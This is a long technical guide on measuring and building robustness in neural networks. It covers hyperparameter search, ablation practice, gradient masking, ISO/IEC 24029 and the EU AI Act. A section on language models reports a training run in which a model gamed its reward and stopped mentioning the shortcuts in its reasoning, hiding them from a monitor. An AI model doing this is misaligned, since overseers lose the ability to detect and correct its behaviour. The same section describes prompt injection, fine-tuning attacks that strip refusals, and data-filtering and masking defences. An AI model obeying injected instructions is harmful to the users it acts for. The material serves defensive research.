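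A related problem occurs when developers adapt models that link pictures and text. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trained such models adversarially on some classes and found that robustness carried over poorly to new classes. This problem persisted at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 training passes.

In ordinary training, stopping early can leave a network less robust. Fahradyan and colleagues describe networks that become resistant to small attacks long after their test accuracy has levelled off, so a developer who stops when clean accuracy stops improving would miss this gain. In both kinds of training, developers should decide when to stop by measuring the kind of robustness the system needs.

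### Running the search

The maker must define the threat model before the first trial, because it determines which settings are good. The packaging machine's likely attacker is an impatient worker who would use queries, and a lower learning rate would probably make the camera easier to fool that way. The worker sees only whether the machine stops, but SquareAttack uses the model's scores, so the maker should test with an attack that uses only the model's decisions.

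1. Write down the attacker's access, the number of queries and the allowed changes, along with any natural disturbances from the requirements.
2. Choose between ordinary and adversarial training before tuning anything else. If white-box attacks are in scope, tuning ordinary training isn't enough.
3. Set a minimum clean accuracy and one score for robustness. If several threats matter equally, use the worst result among them.
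4. Start from a published recipe and vary the learning rate and weight decay together. Draw the values on a logarithmic scale. If the maker drew learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.4, three quarters of the trials would be above 0.1.
5. Test every checkpoint on validation images with the attack or disturbance from step 1, and keep the best one.
6. Save every trial, including crashed and abandoned ones, with its settings, random seed, chosen checkpoint and all its scores.
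7. Retrain the best few settings several times and test them on images that played no part in the search.

The sixth step takes little effort and prevents the common mistake of relying on a lucky result. The best of 100 trials is best partly by luck, and an engineer who sees only that trial can't tell how much luck contributed. With the whole record, the engineer can compare it with trials at neighbouring settings. If those do almost as well, the result will probably hold up when the team retrains the model. A peak like Zimmer and Karame's 41%, with 27% and 18% on either side, needs more runs before anyone relies on it.

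## Safeguards built into language models during training

An attacker can target a language model just by writing text, whereas fooling an image classifier requires altering pixel values. A person might ask the model for help with a weapon, or hide instructions in a document it reads for someone else. The norms used to measure changes to images are of little use for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

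Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, which gives it its language and most of its facts. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can build in safeguards at either stage. Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining has withstood far more tampering than methods applied afterwards. Refusal training is fragile enough that a customer can weaken it by accident.

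### Marking text as instructions or data

An email assistant receives an instruction, such as a request for a summary, and data, which is the email itself. If the email contains an order to forward other messages, the assistant should report that order and not carry it out. Planting such an order is called prompt injection.

Ordinary language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, such as the text of an email. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token gets the same embedding in an instruction as in an email, so the model has to infer the token's role from the context.

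Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give tokens in data a different embedding. They split the list of numbers into pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a,\,b)\;\mapsto\;(-b,\,a)$$

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and a developer can add it to a model that is already pretrained. The model then needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't turn data into instructions by writing fake markers into an email.

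Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained attacks. The comparison models had the same training, with special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. To measure how well a model separated the two, the researchers put an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scored well if it obeyed the instruction when it was among the instructions and ignored it when it was among the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and in most cases the models stayed about as useful.

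The effect on attacks was less even. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six models. In the first four tests the attack is hidden in the data, and in the last four a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

| Test | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
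| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | 56.1% | 46.7% |
| Purple | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On the out-of-distribution StruQ test, almost the whole gain came from Qwen 3 8B, where the attack success rate fell from 45% to 8%, and Mistral 7B, where it fell from 24% to 11%. The other four models averaged 50% without ASIDE and 49% with it. Even the Qwen figure is uncertain, because the comparison model's results had a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs.

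There is good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement. An ASIDE model followed planted text almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from that text's embeddings alone. An earlier design, ISE, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, brought no consistent benefit. The difference between instructions and data was clear at ISE's first layer but faded in later ones, while in ASIDE it persisted.

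ASIDE suits software in which the source of each text is known in advance. If a user pastes a question and a document into one chat message, the software can't identify which embeddings to rotate. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges and used fixed collections of attacks, so their results provide little evidence of how well ASIDE resists someone who keeps rewording an attack until it works. More than a quarter of attacks succeeded on one test, so an email assistant that uses ASIDE should still have to ask before forwarding messages.

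### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

A model can't recall what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how far this protects a model whose weights are public. They chose biology knowledge related to biological weapons and built a filter with two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two listed words stay in the training data. This passes about 92% of documents at almost no cost.
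2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 graphics cards.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the main part of pretraining, they used the blocklist alone for both kinds of filtered model and dropped every document it flagged (8.4% of the total). The classifier affected the filtering only in a shorter final phase. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the two-stage filter would work if a developer used it throughout pretraining to keep more harmless biology text.

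The standard test uses multiple-choice questions with four options as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, without including any. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

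One study compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains the model to scramble its internal values on hazardous topics. Both worked about equally well on models that had not been fine-tuned further. After some fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the hazard, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models didn't change.

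The filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate tampering, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. However, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which a determined group could easily manage, and nobody knows how much more fine-tuning would overcome the models' resistance.

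A filtered model can also use hazardous information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model. This is reasonable for single facts, but less convincing for a capable model that can combine a hundred passages into a plan.

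The team also tried training the filtered models further on false documents about the same topics to make the knowledge harder to restore, but this failed. It often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the documents made them familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

Filtering training data probably works best for facts that appear in a small, recognisable set of documents, and there is no such set to remove for a tendency to flatter or deceive. Larger models may also be better at working out the missing facts from general science, and 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards.

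### Confining a capability to parameters that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and they remove knowledge from honest users too. A vaccine laboratory may need the very biology that the developer left out. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an alternative in which the model learns the hazardous material, but only in a chosen part of the network. The method multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. Applied directly to the weights, with plain SGD, the update is

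$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\; m(x_t)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x_t)$$

The mask $m(x_t)$ is 1 for each weight that the example $x_t$ may change and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a document labelled hazardous, the mask might allow changes to only 5% of the weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The original method masks gradients as they pass between layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead masks the gradients of the weights, as in the formula, and calls this selective gradient masking. This interferes less with what the rest of the network learns and, when applied to every layer, keeps more of the hazardous material out of that part of the network.

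The paper tested selective masking by training a model on Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. It compared the method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter for the same loss of other knowledge.

Masking's advantage over filtering matters most when labels are wrong. Suppose 100,000 documents are hazardous and the classifier catches 95,000. A filter leaves the other 5,000 in the training data, where they can change any weight. With masking, the designated weights have already been trained on the 95,000 labelled documents, so the unlabelled ones mostly adjust those same weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured the size of the gradients in each part of the network and found this pattern. Both masking methods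 removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did when some labels were wrong.

The evidence for masking is weaker than the evidence for filtering because it comes from Wikipedia articles, which are cleaner and easier to sort than text from the open web. Masking is appealing because one training run can produce two models. A company could offer the complete version to vetted laboratories and the reduced one to everyone else. If it publishes the weights, it has to delete the designated ones first, because anyone could turn them back on if they were only disabled.

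### Fine-tuning without losing earlier safety training

Many companies fine-tune a model for their own work after someone else has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even if every new example is harmless. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poorly chosen training settings cause most of the damage.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Dolly, a public set of about 14,400 harmless instructions. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before changing the weights. The table compares the usual settings with the best ones they found and with a form of weight averaging:

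| | Usual settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Score on harmless requests in a similar style | 80.5% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |

Tuning alone did about as well on plain requests as mixing extra safety examples into the training data, which gave 4.8%. Answers to plain requests were counted as safe if they contained a standard refusal phrase, a crude test that can misjudge an answer either way. The disguised requests are more worrying, because more than a third still succeeded with the best method. However, the comparison leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so some of these failures may have already been present. Tuning also lowered the score on harmless requests by almost 6 points.

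Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to how little the weights can move before the model stops refusing. When they added random noise to the original weights, refusals disappeared well before the model became much less useful. A high learning rate or a small batch makes training steps larger or more erratic, so they are more likely to move the weights out of the region where the model still refuses.

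A low learning rate works differently here than in the image experiments, because the model is already safe when this training starts and a low rate keeps the weights close to that starting point. The image models started from random weights, and a low rate led to sharper solutions, which query attacks could fool more easily. A developer therefore can't apply advice about learning rates from one kind of training to the other.

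*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) supports the finding on learning rates. Harmful answers became more common at rates above 0.00005 and then levelled off. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. When they fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another public dataset, none of the plain harmful requests succeeded, and the model was more useful than the one trained on Dolly.

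The weight averaging needs a closer look before anyone adopts it. Kim and colleagues give the rule as

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t}=\kappa\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1}+(1-\kappa)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current weights and $\kappa$ (written $\eta$ in the paper) is the share of the old average that each step keeps. They credit the method with holding on to the original model. But with $\kappa = 0.25$, the original's share after five steps is $0.25^5$, or less than 0.1%, and fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps or more. If training instead continues from the average each time, the rule only shortens every step by a quarter.

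Neither reading explains the results. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the rule should hardly change anything, yet the success rate of plain requests fell from 16.0% to 10.2%. The paper also gives 0.1 as its standard setting in one place and attributes the 2.7% result to 0.25 in another. The benefit may be real, but the published formula isn't enough to reproduce it with confidence. LoRA, a common method that restricts how the weights can change, reached 3.7% in the same comparison and is easier to adopt.

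Researchers also disagree about whether good settings can remove the problem. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the directions in which the weights should move to improve task performance and to preserve safety, and found that they conflict. If so, every step that improves task performance also makes the model somewhat less safe. Careful settings would then limit the loss of safety by avoiding unnecessary changes to the weights, which fits Kim and colleagues' results, but couldn't eliminate it for every task.

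Special methods for preserving safety have costs of their own. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) compares several on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measuring both attack success, averaged over four kinds of harmful request, and performance on a mathematics test:

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.7% | 21.5 |
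| SafeDelta | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| Lisa | 6.8% | 8.8 |
| RSN-Tune | 24.5% | 19.6 |
| WSR-Tune (the paper's method) | 6.4% | 22.4 |

SafeDelta and Lisa improved safety by about 2 points but lost more than half of the mathematical ability that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. RSN-Tune made safety much worse. WSR-Tune did best on both measures, but it was only 2.3 points safer than ordinary fine-tuning, and its inventors ran the comparison. A team with limited time should try a lower learning rate, larger batches and LoRA before any of these methods.

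An average safety score can hide failures on individual requests, whatever the training method. Fine-tuning might make a model slightly safer on 95 test requests and much less safe on the other 5, so the average improves while five new attacks succeed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the share of requests on which safety gets worse. Developers can apply the same idea without the paper's training method by comparing the model's answers to each request before and after fine-tuning.

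### Training that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers run monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to pass a programming test by detecting the test instead of solving the problem. Such shortcuts are called reward hacks because they earn reward in training without completing the task as intended. The monitor is an external safeguard, but it works only if the written reasoning continues to reflect what the model is actually doing, which depends on training.

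In the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

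The number of reward hacks also seems to have risen. In the same passage, Google reports that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which about 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. The number of hacks that the monitor could not detect in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled.

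This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause of the difference. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. If mentioning a shortcut reduces the model's reward, it is easier for the model to stop mentioning the shortcut than to give up a shortcut that increases its reward.

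In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Thezvi thinks that such practices have not yet done much damage to monitoring, but that indirect pressure from other parts of training may be adding to the damage. A developer can guard against direct pressure by checking which text the grader receives before each run. During the run, the developer should check a sample of solutions for shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, since only this reveals shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention.

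### Weighing built-in protection against external classifiers

A developer can revise an external classifier in days, but correcting a pretraining filter means repeating pretraining. Google used this flexibility when it released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, the company planned to keep revising the model's guardrails with early testers' feedback before offering it more widely.

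External protection can also differ between users. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google gave trusted security teams a version of Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. Filtered pretraining is less flexible, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing documents. This would take advantage of the filtered model's ability to use supplied text, which is a weakness when the weights are public.

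For a hosted model, it makes sense to put rules that change often into classifiers and to use built-in protection where classifiers are weak. ASIDE is a good candidate for software that passes emails or web pages to a model, because it marks all the data in the same way and doesn't have to recognise each disguised instruction, as a classifier does. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model can cap the learning rate and test every customised version before serving it. It should also retest its monitors after each training run, because Google's run shows that training can weaken an unchanged monitor.

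The choice of safeguards is different for open-weight models, because users can run them without the classifier. Refusal training offers little protection against a deliberate attacker if even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. Of the methods tested here, filtering the pretraining data has the best evidence of withstanding fine-tuning. Circuit breaking is worth adding for users who run the model unmodified.

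Before pretraining starts, perhaps a year before release, the developer has to decide whether to filter hazardous material out of the training data or confine the hazardous knowledge to weights that can be deleted later. It should keep the blocklist, the classifier's threshold and a sample of the removed documents, partly because providers of general-purpose models can have legal duties to document their training data. If the developer did neither and first considers publishing the weights when the model is finished, the strongest protections are no longer available. It should then test how much harm the model could do with every safeguard removed, and base the decision to publish on the result.

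## Testing whether a design choice improved robustness

If a team changes a network's activation function, retrains the network and measures higher robust accuracy, the new function may be the reason. The gain could also come from more careful tuning of the new version, lucky starting weights, or an attack that no longer works properly on the changed network.

An ablation changes one design choice and holds the rest fixed, so that the other explanations can be ruled out:

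1. Fix the threat model, including the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. Lower learning rates helped Zimmer and Karame against transfer attacks but hurt against query attacks, so a team that picks the attack afterwards can get either result.
2. Set aside test data that nobody will use to make any choice.
3. Change one factor. Match the two versions in parameters and computing budget.
4. Tune both versions equally hard, over ranges written down in advance.
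5. Train the best setting of each version from several random seeds.
6. Run the same attacks on both, then try to break the better one.

The comparison should include a version with ordinary training, to show how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, depending on the benchmark. For the most robust model on each benchmark, the loss against an ordinary model of the same period was 4 to 21 points, or 4 to 14 points where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture was available. Papers rarely report this loss, and its size depends on the baseline.

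### Tuning the baseline as hard as the proposal

A design choice can seem to improve robustness only because the baseline was poorly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in comparisons of training speed. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers for language models were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a model with 100 million parameters made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Of the ten other optimisers tested, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

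Giving both versions the same settings isn't fair either, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. Even careful studies can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was faster than Mars, another optimiser, while a benchmark from the same period found the reverse. They suspect that batch size explains most of the difference, since the other study's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000.

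The range of the hyperparameter search can also decide the result. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only Adam's learning rate, SGD had the higher test accuracy. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's division, the difference disappeared, probably because the wider search included large values of $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than Adam's estimate of each gradient's size, Adam divides every weight's step by almost the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum.

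Confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem, because they reflect variation between runs, not the choice of range. Cooper and colleagues measured clean accuracy, so their result doesn't overturn the evidence that SGD gives more robust CNNs than Adam, but it is a reason to ask what each search covered. They also prove that a modified random search can avoid contradictory conclusions within a fixed computing budget, though its conclusion may still be wrong. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) advises researchers to state how they chose their search ranges, and warns that reproducibility is not enough, because rerunning a badly chosen search gives the same misleading answer.

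### Models that tie on the test set

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on clean test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

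D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the test set, and which one training produces depends on chance. This also affected a classifier of retinal photographs, where the performance of ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A hospital with that camera could get a good copy or a bad one, and the standard test wouldn't show which.

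If a team trains each of two designs once, seed variation alone gives the difference between them on pixelated images a standard deviation of $2.4\sqrt{2}$, or 3.4 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be luck. With $n$ seeds per design, the standard error of the difference between the averages is $2.4\sqrt{2/n}$, which falls to about 1 point with 12 seeds per design. For changes in brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, a single run of each design already gives a standard error below 1 point. A team can estimate how many seeds the comparison needs from a few pilot runs of the baseline.

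### Sampling error and the best checkpoint

The choice of test images adds an error of its own. Suppose design A has a robust accuracy of 28% on 1,000 independent images and design B has 30% on another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{1000}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{1000}}\approx 0.0203$$

or 2.03 percentage points. The lead of 2 points is therefore about one standard error, and two equally robust designs would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +6 points. The team would need about 4,100 images per design before a 2-point lead reached two standard errors.

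Testing both designs on the same images usually takes fewer images than testing each on a separate set, because only the images on which they disagree affect the measured difference. If B alone is right on 50 of 1,000 images and A alone on 30, B leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{80}/1000$, or 0.9 points.

Pictures from the same video are not independent. The packaging machine's roughly 1,000 pictures of hands per shift come from only 20 entries. If the model gets either all or none of the pictures in an entry right, the standard error of a 30% accuracy is 10 percentage points, not the 1.4 it would be if the pictures were independent. The maker should therefore use the number of entries as the sample size.

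Teams often save time by testing on fewer images with a shorter attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four parts. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Such a difference does little harm when both designs get the same shortened test, but it makes a new design look more robust than it is when its accuracy is compared with published figures.

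Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates a result. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. On 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 53% on average on those images, but 50% on new ones. Checkpoints from one run share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may have this bias. They chose checkpoints by robustness on a small validation subset and reported results on the full test set, so any overlap between the two would inflate the scores. A separate test set removes this bias, but checkpoints for both designs must also be selected by the same rule. Reporting the proposed design at its best checkpoint and the baseline at its last gives the proposal an unfair advantage, because the baseline's score also reflects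 robust overfitting.

### When the attack gets no useful gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack, so the attack fails even though successful changes to the input exist. Suppose the inputs to the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.5 are all multiples of 0.1, and the developer adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, PGD never moves from its starting point, and the model looks robust at almost any budget. But an attacker can still move each input by 0.16 in the direction that lowers the score without rounding. Each change rounds to 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.8 and flips the answer. Rounding has raised the threshold only from 0.125 to 0.15.

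*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Modifying the attack's loss function solved the problem.

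Even the random seed can decide whether masking occurs. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | SquareAttack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
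| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A team that chose between these runs using PGD results would have picked the one that was half as robust. SquareAttack revealed the gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients.

Seven of ten runs showed gradient masking with a batch size of 256, and none did with 512. An ablation of batch size that measured robustness with PGD alone could therefore make models trained with the smaller batch appear more robust than they are.

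Li and colleagues also tracked whether the attack had finished its work. If the attack ends at the image $x'$, the measure is

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\langle x+\delta-x',\,\nabla_x L(x')\rangle$$

The largest further rise in loss that the gradient predicts within the perturbation budget is close to zero when the attack has converged. In the run with gradient masking, this value rose sharply during training while PGD accuracy hardly changed, so a developer can use it as an early warning of masking.

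### Attacks written for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. If the defence includes a step that blocks gradients, such as rounding, the attacker runs the model normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used such attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. One compression model did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attack used an approximation instead. Another model, which produced more realistic pictures, lost little robust accuracy.

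Developers tend to be poor at attacking their own designs, so someone with no stake in the design should attack it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Weak testing also persists in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences against reconstructing training data had looked stronger than they were, because researchers had tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more data.

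A few quick checks can show whether an attack is working properly. An attacker who can see the weights can do anything that an attacker without access can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a query or transfer attack. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a larger perturbation budget should never raise the model's accuracy under attack. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 has to fall to 10% or below. If any of 100,000 random changes fools the model where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is not working properly.

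Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend running the attack on an undefended version of the model. If it fails there too, the fault is in the attack. They also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. But more steps don't always make an attack stronger. Yan and colleagues' Muon-trained WideResNet-34-10 kept 49.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, but only 46.7% under their default ten-step attack, which adapts its step size.

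Passing the usual checks for gradient masking is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that some defences that inject random noise can pass these checks even though their apparent robustness comes from masking.

### Testing more than one budget

AutoAttack is a better minimum test of robustness than PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower when researchers introduced AutoAttack. But it is not the strongest possible attack, and people usually run it at a single perturbation budget.

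Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger change, so one set of attacks gives this figure for every budget. Suppose five images need changes of 2, 6, 9, 9 and 9 steps to fool design A, and 5, 5, 7, 12 and 14 to fool design B. At a budget of 4, B leads 100% to 80%. At 8, A leads 60% to 40%, and at 10, B leads 40% to 0%.

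Such reversals are common. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the standard $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences changed rank by at least five places. Their attack combinations also matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defences that they had not used to design the combinations.

One proposal is to rank defences by how far each defence's curve falls below the best result at every attack budget. This avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but it gives weight to budgets that a particular system may never face. A developer with a written threat model should look at the curve near the required budget and check that a small change in the budget doesn't reverse the result.

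### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys the available methods. Statistical methods measure performance on test inputs, formal methods prove a property for every input in a given range, and empirical methods rely on trials and human judgement.

The second part, a 2023 standard, explains how to use formal methods. An assessor states the property and the range of inputs, then uses a tool to try to prove the property or find a counterexample. For the packaging machine, the property could be that brightening a given picture by up to 20 steps never changes the answer "hand".

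Neither part of ISO/IEC 24029 sets a pass mark or specifies which disturbances matter. Formal tools scale poorly to large networks, and their proofs, like certificates, cover only the stated inputs and changes. Both parts also focus on assessing a network rather than identifying which design choice improved it. An assessor told that a team followed the standard still has to ask how the team tuned the baseline and how many seeds it used.

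### Grounds for rejecting a claim

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence can pass every item on their checklist. A list is therefore more useful for rejecting claims than for accepting them. Rejection means that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the model may turn out to be robust. An assessor should reject a claim that a design choice improved robustness if:

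- the team states no norm, budget or attacker's access, or chose them after seeing results;
- the new version had more parameters, data or computing time than the baseline, and the team credits the design choice with the whole gain;
- the team tuned the new version but copied the baseline's settings from elsewhere;
- each version had only one training run, or the gain is within the variation between seeds;
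- the test images also helped to choose the checkpoint, the settings or the seed;
- the only attack is the one used in training;
- a gradient-free or transfer attack succeeds on many images where the white-box attack fails;
- accuracy stays above guessing at a budget large enough to erase the picture;
- nobody has tried an attack designed for this particular defence;
- the team leaves out clean accuracy, or doesn't say how often the model abstains;
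- the assessor cannot obtain the model and the record of all trials, including the failed ones.

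## What laws and standards require developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires companies to record the key design choices behind a high-risk AI system, including the reasons and assumptions for each choice. It gives no figure for how robust the system must be, so the company must also choose a level and justify it.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy. It can also be a product that needs an independent assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name.

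### Robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15

Three paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 15* matter most for design. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows the provider to achieve this with redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's weaknesses, including, where appropriate, measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

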